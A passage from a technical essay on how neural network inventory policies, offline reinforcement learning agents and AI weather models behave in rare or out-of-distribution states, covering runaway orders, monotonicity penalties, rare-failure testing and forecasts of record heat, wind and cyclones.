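In theory, each extra unit of stock reduces the best order by between zero and one unit, and the reduction is largest for the most recently ordered stock. The learned policies roughly followed this pattern, apart from the violations described earlier. Maggiar and colleagues attribute those violations partly to the narrow range of states the policies visit. Their plots cover only a few products, so we can't determine from them what share of the violations lay outside that range.

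Results on two easier problems support the explanation. When orders arrived immediately, the networks ordered almost exactly one unit less for each extra unit of stock. Training on as few as three products was enough to produce this pattern, though not good target levels. In the other problem, the shop could return surplus units to the supplier for no more than it had paid. The best rule is then to order up to one level, return everything above a second, higher level, and do nothing in between. Stock is high enough to need returning only at the start of a run, so Maggiar and colleagues created surpluses by drawing the initial stock at random between zero and 20 times average demand. The network learned the right pattern even though it had to return stock in only the first of 100 periods.

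So a policy can learn to act well in states that make up about 1% of its training, if the designer makes sure they occur. Both of these problems have only one stock variable, though, so a random start easily covers its range. A problem with a five-period lead time has five stock variables, and dividing each into ten levels gives 100,000 combinations to cover instead of ten.

### Why the average reward stays high

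Maggiar and colleagues scored each policy by its average reward over 100,000 products and 500 periods. Every test run began with no stock, and they excluded the first 20 periods to let the policy settle into its usual states. This is a sensible way to measure steady performance, but it excludes most of the situations in which a wrong slope would matter. Maggiar and colleagues note that bad decisions in states a policy seldom or never visits have little or no effect on its reward.

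Suppose a policy earns 4,300 per period, enters a bad region once in 10,000 periods and loses 1,000 each time. Its average falls by 0.1, or about 0.002%, which is far too little to notice in the table above. If conditions changed and kept the policy in that region, it would lose 1,000 every period.

A second experiment makes the point more directly. Maggiar and colleagues retrained the policies with a structural penalty, subtracting

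λ Σ max(0, g)²

from the reward in each period. Here g is the amount by which a slope violates one of the theoretical conditions, the sum runs over the conditions, and λ sets the penalty's weight. An order that rises by 0.01 for each unit of stock has a violation of 0.01. With λ = 1,000,000, that costs 100 per period, a large amount next to a reward of about 4,300.

The penalty moved the plotted policies closer to the shape that theory requires, including in the unusual states where the later deliveries in transit were all zero. These visible changes in orders hardly affected rewards. Across six lead times and five values of λ, the effect on rewards ranged from a loss of 0.26% to a gain of 0.07%. The losses may partly reflect slower training, since every run stopped after the same number of passes through the data.

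The penalty acts only in states that the policy visits during training, so it is a little surprising that it helped in unusual states at all. One possible reason is that these policies use ELU units, which output z when z is positive and e^z − 1 when it is negative. A ReLU unit contributes nothing to the slope when z is negative, but an ELU unit at z = −3 still contributes about 5% of its full amount. A unit that would push orders up at high stock can therefore already affect the slope slightly at ordinary stock, where a strong penalty can correct it. Maggiar and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the effect fades quickly, to below 0.01% at z = −10. They warn that penalising only visited states can't guarantee correct slopes elsewhere.

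### A test with Christmas and an earthquake

Maggiar and colleagues tested whether wrong slopes matter when conditions change, using weekly sales from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery retailer. The data, which Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) had processed, contain about 33,000 sales histories from 54 stores between January 2013 and August 2017. Sales jumped at Christmas and after the April 2016 earthquake. Prices and costs were still simulated.

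The policies trained on the first 42 weeks of 2013. The first 16 only supplied demand history, which left 26 weeks of decisions and no Christmas. The inputs contained no calendar information. The policies were tested on 30,000 products over 162 weeks of decisions, using sales from January 2014 onwards. Those weeks included three Christmases and the earthquake. Orders took five weeks to arrive.

Maggiar and colleagues drew 200 training sets for each of five sample sizes. They trained two policies on each set, one with the penalty and one without it, for a total of 2,000 policies. The table gives the median test reward.

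| Products in training | Without penalty | With penalty | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119.28 | 2,133.85 | 0.69% |
| 500 | 2,180.35 | 2,183.64 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 2,198.36 | 2,199.62 | 0.06% |
| 5,000 | 2,229.50 | 2,229.74 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2,240.17 | 2,240.19 | 0.00% |

The penalty does little for the median reward. Without it, however, the mean reward was far below the median, at −734,987 for policies trained on 1,000 products and about −4.4 billion for those trained on 100. One policy in 200 is enough to cause such a gap. If 199 policies trained on 1,000 products had earned the median, a single policy with a reward of about −147 million would bring the mean down to −734,987.

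With 10,000 products, the mean without the penalty was 2,232, only 8 below the median. The total shortfall across the 200 policies was only about 1,550, which rules out a failure on that scale. Maggiar and colleagues conclude that the penalised policies were much more robust, even those trained on the smallest samples.

One of the plotted failures is a policy trained on 1,000 products. It held more stock than the version with the penalty from the start, and after the earthquake both its orders and its stock kept growing. Plots for a single product, whose stock usually lay between 0 and 300, show the cause. Within that range, the policies with and without the penalty ordered almost the same amounts. Above it, the policy without the penalty kept ordering even when stock was very high, so each surplus led to a larger one, as in the constructed example of a runaway order.

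A surge in demand can end in a surplus, probably because of the delivery delay. Suppose a product sells 60 units a week and the policy keeps six weeks of demand, 360 units, on hand and in transit. Sales triple to 180, and the network treats the increase as permanent, raising the total to 1,080. If sales then fall back to 60, the shop has 18 weeks of stock on the shelf or on its way. A correct policy stops ordering until the stock falls, but one with a rising slope in this region orders more.

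The penalty may have helped partly by reducing ordinary overfitting, as well as by correcting slopes in unfamiliar states. Alvo and colleagues warn that generic fully connected inventory policies easily overfit spurious correlations, and the higher median with only 100 products is consistent with that. Maggiar and colleagues also don't report how many of the 200 policies failed at each sample size.

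More data seems to have prevented the worst failures even without a penalty. A single network serves all the products, so training on a larger sample exposes it to more products with large stocks or volatile sales. States that are missing from the training data with 100 products may appear with 10,000. Adding products is probably cheaper than it sounds for a large retailer, but it can't protect against a shock larger than any in the products' records.

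Strange actions in rare states can also undermine a company's trust in a policy. Maggiar and colleagues note that business partners will hesitate to adopt a policy that breaks simple rules, such as buying less when stock is higher. A manager who sees one absurd order can't easily tell that the policy almost never visits that state.

### Policies that hold up

Unpenalised policies don't always fail when conditions change. In another experiment with the Favorita data, Maggiar and colleagues trained a policy on a full year of decisions for about 33,000 products. That year included a Christmas, and the network received the number of weeks left until the next one. Orders arrived immediately. Over the 85 weeks before the earthquake, the policy earned 0.62% more than a system that forecast demand and then computed an order. Over a 156-week test that included the earthquake, it earned 0.85% more.

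Nothing here suggests a runaway order. But this policy had more training data than most of those in the shock test, its data included a Christmas, and it had no deliveries in transit to track. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

Policies can also produce sensible outputs in unusual states. Maggiar and colleagues trained policies that order from both a fast, expensive supplier and a slow, cheap one, then examined states with nothing in transit, which the policies would rarely have visited. As the slow supplier's lead time grew, the orders placed with it became nearly constant, whatever the stock on hand. Theorists have proved that a constant order from the slow supplier is optimal in the limit of very long lead times, so the policies were close to a correct pattern even in these rare states. The evidence is again a set of plots for one product.

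Pension withdrawals allow a closer check because numerical methods can compute the best policy on a grid of wealth levels. Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, trained two networks to manage a retiree's savings. One chooses how much to withdraw at each date within fixed limits, and the other divides the remaining money among investments. Both receive only the time and current wealth. When plotted, their decisions agreed closely with the grid solution, and the results also held on a large set of new simulated scenarios.

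The agreement is impressive because the best withdrawal rule jumps between the minimum and maximum withdrawal. Suppose the rule withdraws 30 below some wealth level and 60 above it. A continuous network has to pass through 45 somewhere, and at that point its error is 15. More training can make the transition steeper but can't remove it.

Chen and Dang prove that this needn't matter for the objective, which combines a reward, such as total expected withdrawals, with a measure of risk. As the networks and the training sample grow, the best value the networks achieve on the sample converges to the true optimum. They assume, among other conditions, that wealth stays within fixed bounds and that, when the retiree follows the best policy, it has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. Wrong withdrawals then affect fewer scenarios as the band around the jump where they occur narrows.

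However, the theorem guarantees only that the value of the objective converges, not that the policy chooses a good action in every state. The value would still converge if the policy were badly wrong at wealth levels that a retiree never reaches under it. The plotted comparison is therefore better evidence of good behaviour across states, but it comes from a favourable case. The policy has only two inputs, and random investment returns probably spread wealth widely during training, whereas an inventory policy that works well keeps its own stock in a narrow range.

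Some of the risk measures that Chen and Dang allow would make rare losses more visible in training. One is the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5% of final wealth. With W for final wealth and α = 0.05, it equals the largest value, over all ξ, of

E[ξ + (1/α) min(W − ξ, 0)].

The best ξ is the level that W falls below 5% of the time, and every unit of loss below it counts 1/α = 20 times. A rare disastrous run would influence an inventory policy trained this way far more than one trained on average profit, but only if the run occurs in training. The grocery policies' training included no earthquake, so no choice of α would have prepared them for one.

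### How training moves the visited states

A small change in a policy can move the states it visits a long way. Suppose a shop sells 60 units per period and orders

q(y) = c − 0.02y,

where y is the stock on hand and c is a constant that training adjusts. Stock settles where orders equal sales, at y = (c − 60)/0.02. With c = 62 this is 100 units, and with c = 64 it is 200. An update that raises orders by only 2 units therefore doubles the usual stock. Over a simulated run of 100 periods, stock covers about 87% of the distance to its new level, so most of the new training data comes from states that the network has seldom seen.

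*Deep Learning in the Sequence Space* (Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička, 2025) uses neural networks to solve models of whole economies. It describes how an update to the network can push the simulated economy into sparsely covered states, where the network's outputs may be poor. Large errors there cause another large update and possibly another jump. The paper's remedy is to give the network the recent history of outside shocks as input instead of the economy's current state. The policy can't influence the shocks, so the training distribution stays the same however the network changes.

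Inventory policies have this protection for most of their inputs, because demand, prices and costs don't depend on the shop's orders. In the simulated problem with a five-period lead time, only 5 of the 41 inputs depend on those orders, namely the stock on hand and four deliveries in transit. In theory, orders must fall as these five inputs rise, so monotonicity matters most for the same inputs whose training distribution changes with the policy.

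The training method may narrow coverage further. Many reinforcement learning methods make a policy act partly at random to find out which actions work better. Maggiar and colleagues instead differentiate the profit of a simulated run with respect to the network's weights. Alvo and colleagues recommend this technique because it avoids repeatedly running randomised policies. The gradients are less noisy as a result. But random actions also produce unplanned surpluses and shortages, so without random actions the designer has to supply such states through the starting conditions.

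In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that training ReLU policies for simulated movement tasks only moderately increased the density of linear pieces along the path of states that the fully trained policy takes. They kept this path fixed and counted how many pieces it crossed at different stages of training. They were checking whether training refines a network mainly in the regions its policy visits, which would mean more and smaller pieces there, and so finer control.

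The paths grew longer as the policies improved, and the density of pieces along each policy's current path fell. Training evidently improved these policies mostly by adjusting existing pieces, not by gathering many new ones around the visited states. Cohan and colleagues didn't examine monotonicity, but their result gives no reason to think that the function becomes simple elsewhere. Creases remain in regions the policy never visits, and the slope can change sign at any crease.

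### When a policy seeks out its own errors

The policies discussed so far had no particular tendency to enter badly fitted regions, but offline reinforcement learning can produce policies that do. In offline learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, and can't try anything new during training. This is attractive in medicine or robotics, where a bad action can be dangerous or expensive.

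Many offline methods train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The target for each recorded step is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, γ is a discount factor just below 1, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all possible actions a′. The recorded data may contain no example of the action with the highest estimate. In that case the estimate is an extrapolation, and the maximum favours whichever extrapolations happen to be too high.

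Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate is about 1.54 on average. This excess enters the target for the preceding step, and then the target for the step before that. If every step adds new errors of the same size and γ = 0.99, the overestimate settles at about 150.

Suppose an inventory policy is trained on recorded orders of 0 to 100 units, and the estimated value rises by 2 for each extra unit throughout that range because demand was usually high. Because of its form, a ReLU network may continue this linear trend beyond 100, so that the estimated value of ordering 500 units is 800 higher than that of ordering 100. The policy then chooses 500. If it could try this order in a real or simulated shop, the cost of the surplus would correct the estimate, but fixed data provides no such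 correction.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup identified the problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019) and called it extrapolation error. They trained two policies at the same time from the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse, although both used the same learning algorithm. To address this, they restricted the policy to actions similar to those in the data. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Zhou and colleagues instead trained the network to give low values to actions that the data don't support.

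Later work suggests that overestimated actions are only part of the problem. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues compared several possible causes of poor performance and found that a major cause was often how the policy behaved in new states it reached after training. Offline learning therefore shares the problem seen in the inventory study. Even with good value estimates, a policy can reach states outside the recorded data and act badly in them.

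More data hasn't fully solved the problem either. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) tested offline methods on difficult tasks with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and many of the methods levelled off well below the best possible performance. The main cause seemed to be the number of decisions in each task, since errors in value estimates accumulate from step to step. Methods that shortened the chain of estimates did much better.

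The Amazon policies avoid value overestimation because their training computes the consequences of any order by replaying a product's demand history, rather than estimating the value of untried actions. An order of 500 therefore incurs its full simulated cost. This is possible because customers' demand doesn't depend on how much the shop orders. The replay is less reliable when stock ran out, because recorded sales then understate demand, as they do in some of the grocery data. It also gives accurate consequences only for the states and orders that occur in simulated runs, so the policies could still be wrong elsewhere.

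### Why random tests miss rare failures

If a policy fails in 1 of 100,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 random test runs will include no failures. It takes about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That many runs may be practical for a simulated shop, but each run of a detailed driving or robot simulator can be slow.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that this was a practical problem for policies of the time. They tested policies that drove simulated cars and controlled a simulated humanoid. Random testing could miss failures entirely, and sometimes even as much computing power as training used wasn't enough to evaluate a policy properly.

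Their alternative was to test mainly in situations where failure was likely, and then correct for having chosen them. Suppose 1 starting situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the policy fails in 10% of these and in no others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who makes half of all test runs dangerous will see about five failures in 100 runs. Dangerous situations are 5,000 times more common in the test than in reality, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimated rate is

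5 × (1/5,000)/100 = 1/100,000.

Testing a policy only in dangerous situations takes 100 runs instead of hundreds of thousands, but the tester has to know which situations are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues learned this from weaker versions of the same policy, saved earlier in training, which failed more often and so provided examples. Their method found failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours, while random testing took days. It works best if the final policy still fails in situations like those where the earlier versions failed. It could miss a failure that appears only late in training.

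Neither method finds failures in situations that the test simulator can't produce. If the grocery policies had been tested only on simulated versions of ordinary weeks in 2013, a million runs might have contained nothing like the earthquake. A tester can get round this by giving the policy a state directly instead of waiting for a run to reach it. Maggiar and colleagues did this when they plotted orders across a range of stock levels, and they found wrong slopes in policies with excellent average rewards. The tester still has to choose which states to examine and judge which of them a shock could bring about.

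## Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking extremes?

Weather forecasting is a large natural test of how neural networks perform beyond their training data. Developers report which years they trained a model on, so researchers can look for later days that were hotter, colder or windier than any in those years. A single year contains many thousands of such local records, and researchers can compare the AI forecasts with physics-based forecasts of the same days. Unlike a policy, an AI weather model doesn't affect the system it predicts, so the test leaves out problems such as an inventory policy's bad order changing the stock it has to deal with next.

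Most AI weather models take temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities at points across the globe and predict their values a few hours later. Each prediction then becomes the next input, which extends the forecast to ten days or more. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which still hold at temperatures that have never been recorded.

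### Heat, cold and wind records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (Fudan University). They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted later values beyond these limits as records.

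In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up about 1 in 1,100 of the temperatures examined, so errors on them hardly affect the usual average scores. There were far fewer separate weather events than records, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells.

Over all land in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models did better on wind. But when Zhang and colleagues looked only at record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. They found the same pattern in 2018.

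The AI forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and they predicted too few records overall. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with how far the weather exceeded the old record. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and its underprediction of heat and wind records grew only mildly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if forecasts for each place had a soft cap near its most extreme training value.

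A network whose output levels off outside the range of its training data would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. Training on squared error pulls forecasts toward the average even for familiar weather, and testing only on days that turned out extreme makes those forecasts look worse. To isolate the effect of missing data, we need to compare models that differ only in their training data.

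### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so in one version of the data they removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes, and a quarter of the training data. As a control, they removed the same number of snapshots at random but kept all the strong cyclones.

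The test set was 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Networks trained on the full data or the control data predicted its rapid strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa. When the training data contained no strong cyclones, every forecast stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which would mean a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

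When a forecast started after the cyclone had already passed the 988 hPa limit, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken, but the real storm kept strengthening. The predicted pressure drifted back towards familiar values, much as the outputs of image networks can drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs.

The missing cyclones explain this gap, so it is good evidence of a real failure to extrapolate. All the networks had the same loss and were tested on the same events. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the gap, since the control networks were also trained on less data and performed about as well as those trained on everything. The networks trained on the full data also underpredicted the storms, but by much less, and that error must have another cause.

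The usual scores didn't reveal the problem, because all the networks were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. The reduced training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and the two have different wind patterns. The reduced data therefore had no examples of pressures that low combined with the winds of a tropical cyclone.

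Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one type of extreme, because each of their 25 networks took about a week to train. In 2019, Scher and Messori had found a similar failure in a network trained on a much simpler system, the Lorenz-63 equations, which are a standard three-variable model of chaos. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when it was trained on all of the system's states, but performed very poorly on any part they left out of training.

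### When another region has the missing event

Networks can sometimes learn an extreme in one region and predict it in another. Sun and colleagues also trained networks on data that left out strong cyclones from one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These networks correctly predicted that Category 5 storms in that basin would strengthen, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. The transfer between basins surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs contain enough location information for a network to treat each basin separately.

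The same explanation may account for a successful forecast of the heavy rain in Dubai in 2024. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of it by Sun and colleagues. The rainfall was roughly twice the largest amount in the training data for the region, yet GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar weather systems elsewhere in the training data. Hassanzadeh explained in Smart Cities Dive (2026) that a model can forecast an event that is unprecedented in one region if it has occasionally happened in another.

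We can't tell from one successful forecast how often this works. The cyclone experiments suggest that it requires storms with the same mechanism, since the deep storms outside the tropics did not help.

Transfer between regions also makes the records in Zhang and colleagues' study harder to interpret. For example, 30 °C could be a June record for a grid cell in northern Siberia but an ordinary temperature in Spain. Zhang and colleagues count the Siberian day as outside the training data because its temperature exceeds that cell's training range. But a network that uses the same weights for many places has trained on 30 °C very often. A local record doesn't show whether the day is unlike the training data, because that depends on the whole weather pattern.

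### Why perfect forecasts underpredict records

Even a perfect forecast of the conditional mean is too low, on average, on days selected because they broke a heat record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Beyond the record*, a reply to Zhang and colleagues. The atmosphere is chaotic, so today's observations are compatible with a range of temperatures five days from now. Training a network on squared error teaches it to predict the average of that range.

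Write μ for this average and Z for the temperature that actually occurs. Over all days with the same forecast information, Z averages μ, so the forecast is neither too high nor too low. If we keep only the days on which Z exceeded a record u, we discard the lower outcomes. The remaining days therefore satisfy

E[Z | Z > u] > μ,

and the forecast is too low for them on average. Raising u discards more of the lower outcomes, so the shortfall grows or at best stays the same.

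Suppose a perfect forecast is 38 °C, the possible outcomes follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. About 16% of such days break the record, and their average temperature is 41.05 °C, so the forecast is about 3 °C too low on average. Days above 42 °C average 42.75 °C, so the forecast is 4.75 °C too low on average. The shortfall grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though nothing caps the forecast.

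This effect can also reverse the ranking of two forecasts. HRES is a single simulation rather than an average, so it can produce values as extreme as real ones. Suppose a physics-based model's forecasts and the actual temperatures both vary around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and their correlation is 0.9. When this model predicts 30 °C, the actual temperature averages 29 °C. Shrinking every predicted departure from 20 °C by 10% therefore minimizes the squared error, so an AI model that output exactly these shrunken values would have a lower squared error than the physics-based model.

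| Days included | Physics-based: average error | Physics-based: root-mean-square error | Shrunken: average error | Shrunken: root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Actual temperature 32 °C | −1.2 | 2.12 | −2.3 | 2.77 |
| Actual temperature 36 °C | −1.6 | 2.37 | −3.0 | 3.42 |

The shrunken forecast is better over all days but worse on the hottest ones, the same reversal that Zhang and colleagues found. Yet both forecasts contain the same information about extremes, because anyone could undo the shrinkage and recover the other forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite a related study of real forecasts, in which Biegert and colleagues recalibrated AI forecasts and HRES in the same way before comparing them. They found that the AI forecasts often contained more information about extreme outcomes.

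In the example, the shrunken forecast's shortfall grows by 0.19 °C for each extra degree of actual temperature, which matches the share of the temperature's variance that the forecast leaves unexplained. If a two-day forecast typically misses by 1 °C and temperatures vary by 4 °C, that share is only 1/16, so the shortfall should grow by about 0.06 °C per degree. Much faster growth would need another explanation, unless record days are also much harder to predict than ordinary ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore show that growing underprediction doesn't prove a cap, but they don't rule one out.

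To avoid the selection problem, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. Selection by outcome can't explain that result, but the choice of reference data might.

### Two versions of the weather

Researchers need a complete map of the actual weather to calculate errors for every grid cell. Zhang and colleagues mostly checked AI forecasts against ERA5, and HRES forecasts against the HRES analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment each HRES forecast starts. This is common practice, but the two references often differ on which records were set. On a coarser grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 7,754 heat records for 2020 in ERA5 and 4,102 in the HRES analysis, but only 2,548 were in both.

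They then repeated the comparison of the AI models with HRES at a lead time of two days. The table gives the root-mean-square error on records that occurred according to ERA5. The events and forecasts stay the same, and only the reference for measuring errors changes.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
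|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

All three AI models have smaller errors than HRES on heat records when ERA5 is the reference, but larger errors when the HRES analysis is the reference. The same is true for cold records. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, each model has its own reference, which is used both to identify events and to calculate errors. On heat records, HRES then has an error of 1.16 °C, compared with 1.42 to 1.48 °C for the AI models. The temperature result therefore depends heavily on the reference, and the difference between the two references doesn't show which is closer to the real weather.

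The result for wind is more robust, since HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records with either reference. Averaging may still be the cause, because strong winds are often concentrated in small areas and a forecast that averages over their possible positions flattens the peak. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that when GraphCast and HRES both forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, at 0.90 m/s compared with 1.11 m/s for HRES.

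Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the HRES analysis as the reference for all three models, and HRES again performed better. A shared reference is fairer, but this one comes partly from the same physics-based model as the HRES forecast, so the two may share some errors. The new comparison also uses a coarser grid and a longer history for its records, so it isn't an exact replication.

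### Forecasting the whole range of outcomes

A probabilistic model doesn't have to output an average, because it produces an ensemble of different forecasts for the same day. The share of forecasts above a record gives the probability of breaking it. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 2022 weather over land: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast. None of the AI models had trained on data from 2022, and records were values beyond the ERA5 range for 1979 to 2021.

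Their main score for a heat forecast is

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where u is the record, x is the actual temperature, F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score penalises missed records as well as false alarms, and every day counts whether or not a record occurred, so it avoids selection by outcome. To test deeper extremes, Van Velthoven and colleagues raised u above the record in units of s, the standard deviation of the local monthly extreme from year to year.

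The table gives the range of improvements over the physics-based ensemble across the four AI models.

| Extreme | Lead time | At the record | 2s beyond the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 days | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat | 10 days | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold | 2 days | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

The models kept their advantage for cold at every lead time and depth, except that U-Cast was 3.6% worse than the physics-based ensemble at ten days and the deepest threshold. The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three models improved the score at the record by 16% to 19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At ten days and 2s beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also about 5% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage throughout.

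These scores don't show that the AI models predict deep heat records well. Only 28 of the cell-and-time cases in the test were more than 2s beyond a heat record, and the physics-based ensemble forecast such cases about eight times too often, so a model that never forecast them could score well by avoiding false alarms. For heat forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the record came from cases where no record was set. On the 28 deep cases, its forecasts scored 18% worse than the physics-based ones on a measure that covers all temperatures.

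But the AI models had no hard cap at the local record, since they forecast deep heat records between 0.64 and 2.5 times as often as these occurred. Cold records are better evidence of skill because they include 203 cases at the same depth. When one of these cold records occurred, WeatherNext 2's average score was 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble.

The comparison also depends on the reference data. The three models that started from ERA5 were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble at the heat record when measured against the HRES analysis, though mostly better at greater depths. Defining records from ERA5 may also disadvantage the physics-based ensemble, because its usual temperatures differ slightly from ERA5's.

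*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for AI even with the HRES analysis as the reference. The study tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational model based on GenCast, on heat in 2022. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 reduced the score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%, compared with 14% for a standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble. Comparisons with weather stations confirmed the main results.

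Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9% to 16% for the physics-based ensemble after statistical correction. The uncorrected ensemble therefore missed many records because its spread was too narrow or its forecasts were too cool, which statistics can correct without a neural network.

Wessel and colleagues define records relative to 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2's training data ran to 2021, so it may already include some of the temperatures they count as records. They found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many heat records broken by a wide margin. The two studies use different references, grids and thresholds, and part of the AI models' advantage probably depends on these choices.

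Probabilistic models also do well on tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The two operational models outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the result doesn't contradict the experiment with withheld storms. The distribution of storm intensities in their forecasts stayed close to ERA5's, even after further training on the HRES analysis.

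### A ceiling on predicted river flow

Networks that predict river flow from rainfall can have a hard ceiling because of their design. A common choice is an LSTM, which reads the weather day by day. The output h_k of each of its memory units is a number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh, so it always lies between −1 and 1. If the last layer adds these outputs with weights w_k and a constant b, the predicted flow is

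b + Σ w_k h_k ≤ b + Σ |w_k|.

Once training has fixed the weights, no amount of rain can push the prediction above this limit.

For example, if the network has 100 memory units, weights with an average size of 0.6 and b = 5, its prediction can't exceed 65 millimetres of water per day over the area that drains into the river. If a storm should produce a flow of 100, the prediction will be at least 35 too low. In practice the limit is lower than 65, because all 100 units would have to reach their extremes at once with the right signs. In a real river, the flow keeps rising, because most additional rain runs off once the ground is soaked.

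The predicted flow can level off without turning down, so a network can be monotonic and still badly underpredict a flood. Training doesn't guarantee that this ceiling lies above the largest flow in the data, because a few floods add little to the average loss. Training one network on many rivers should raise the ceiling if some of them have had larger floods, which would be another case of learning an extreme from other places.

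### Telling the causes apart

The three explanations for poor forecasts of extremes imply different test results. If a network fails to extrapolate, adding similar events to the training data should improve its forecasts, as it did with cyclones. If the loss smooths the forecasts, forecasts of extremes well inside the training range should also be too weak, and a probabilistic model should do better. If the selection of events is the cause, the problem should shrink when researchers score all forecasts instead of only those for days that turned out extreme.

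GraphCast's developers gave its operational version further training on HRES data from 2016 to 2021. Zhang and colleagues tested that version on 2020, so its training data included the weather that set the records. It still did worse than HRES on those records, and a complete absence of such events from the training data can't be the reason. Smoothing, too few examples of each kind of extreme, and a reference that favours HRES are all more likely reasons.

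Smoothing also affects forecasts of individual events. In December 2022, a cold front crossing the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models did, but made the temperature change too gradual. Similarly, GraphCast located the record rainfall in the Chinese province of Henan in July 2021 better than HRES did, but underestimated the total by more.

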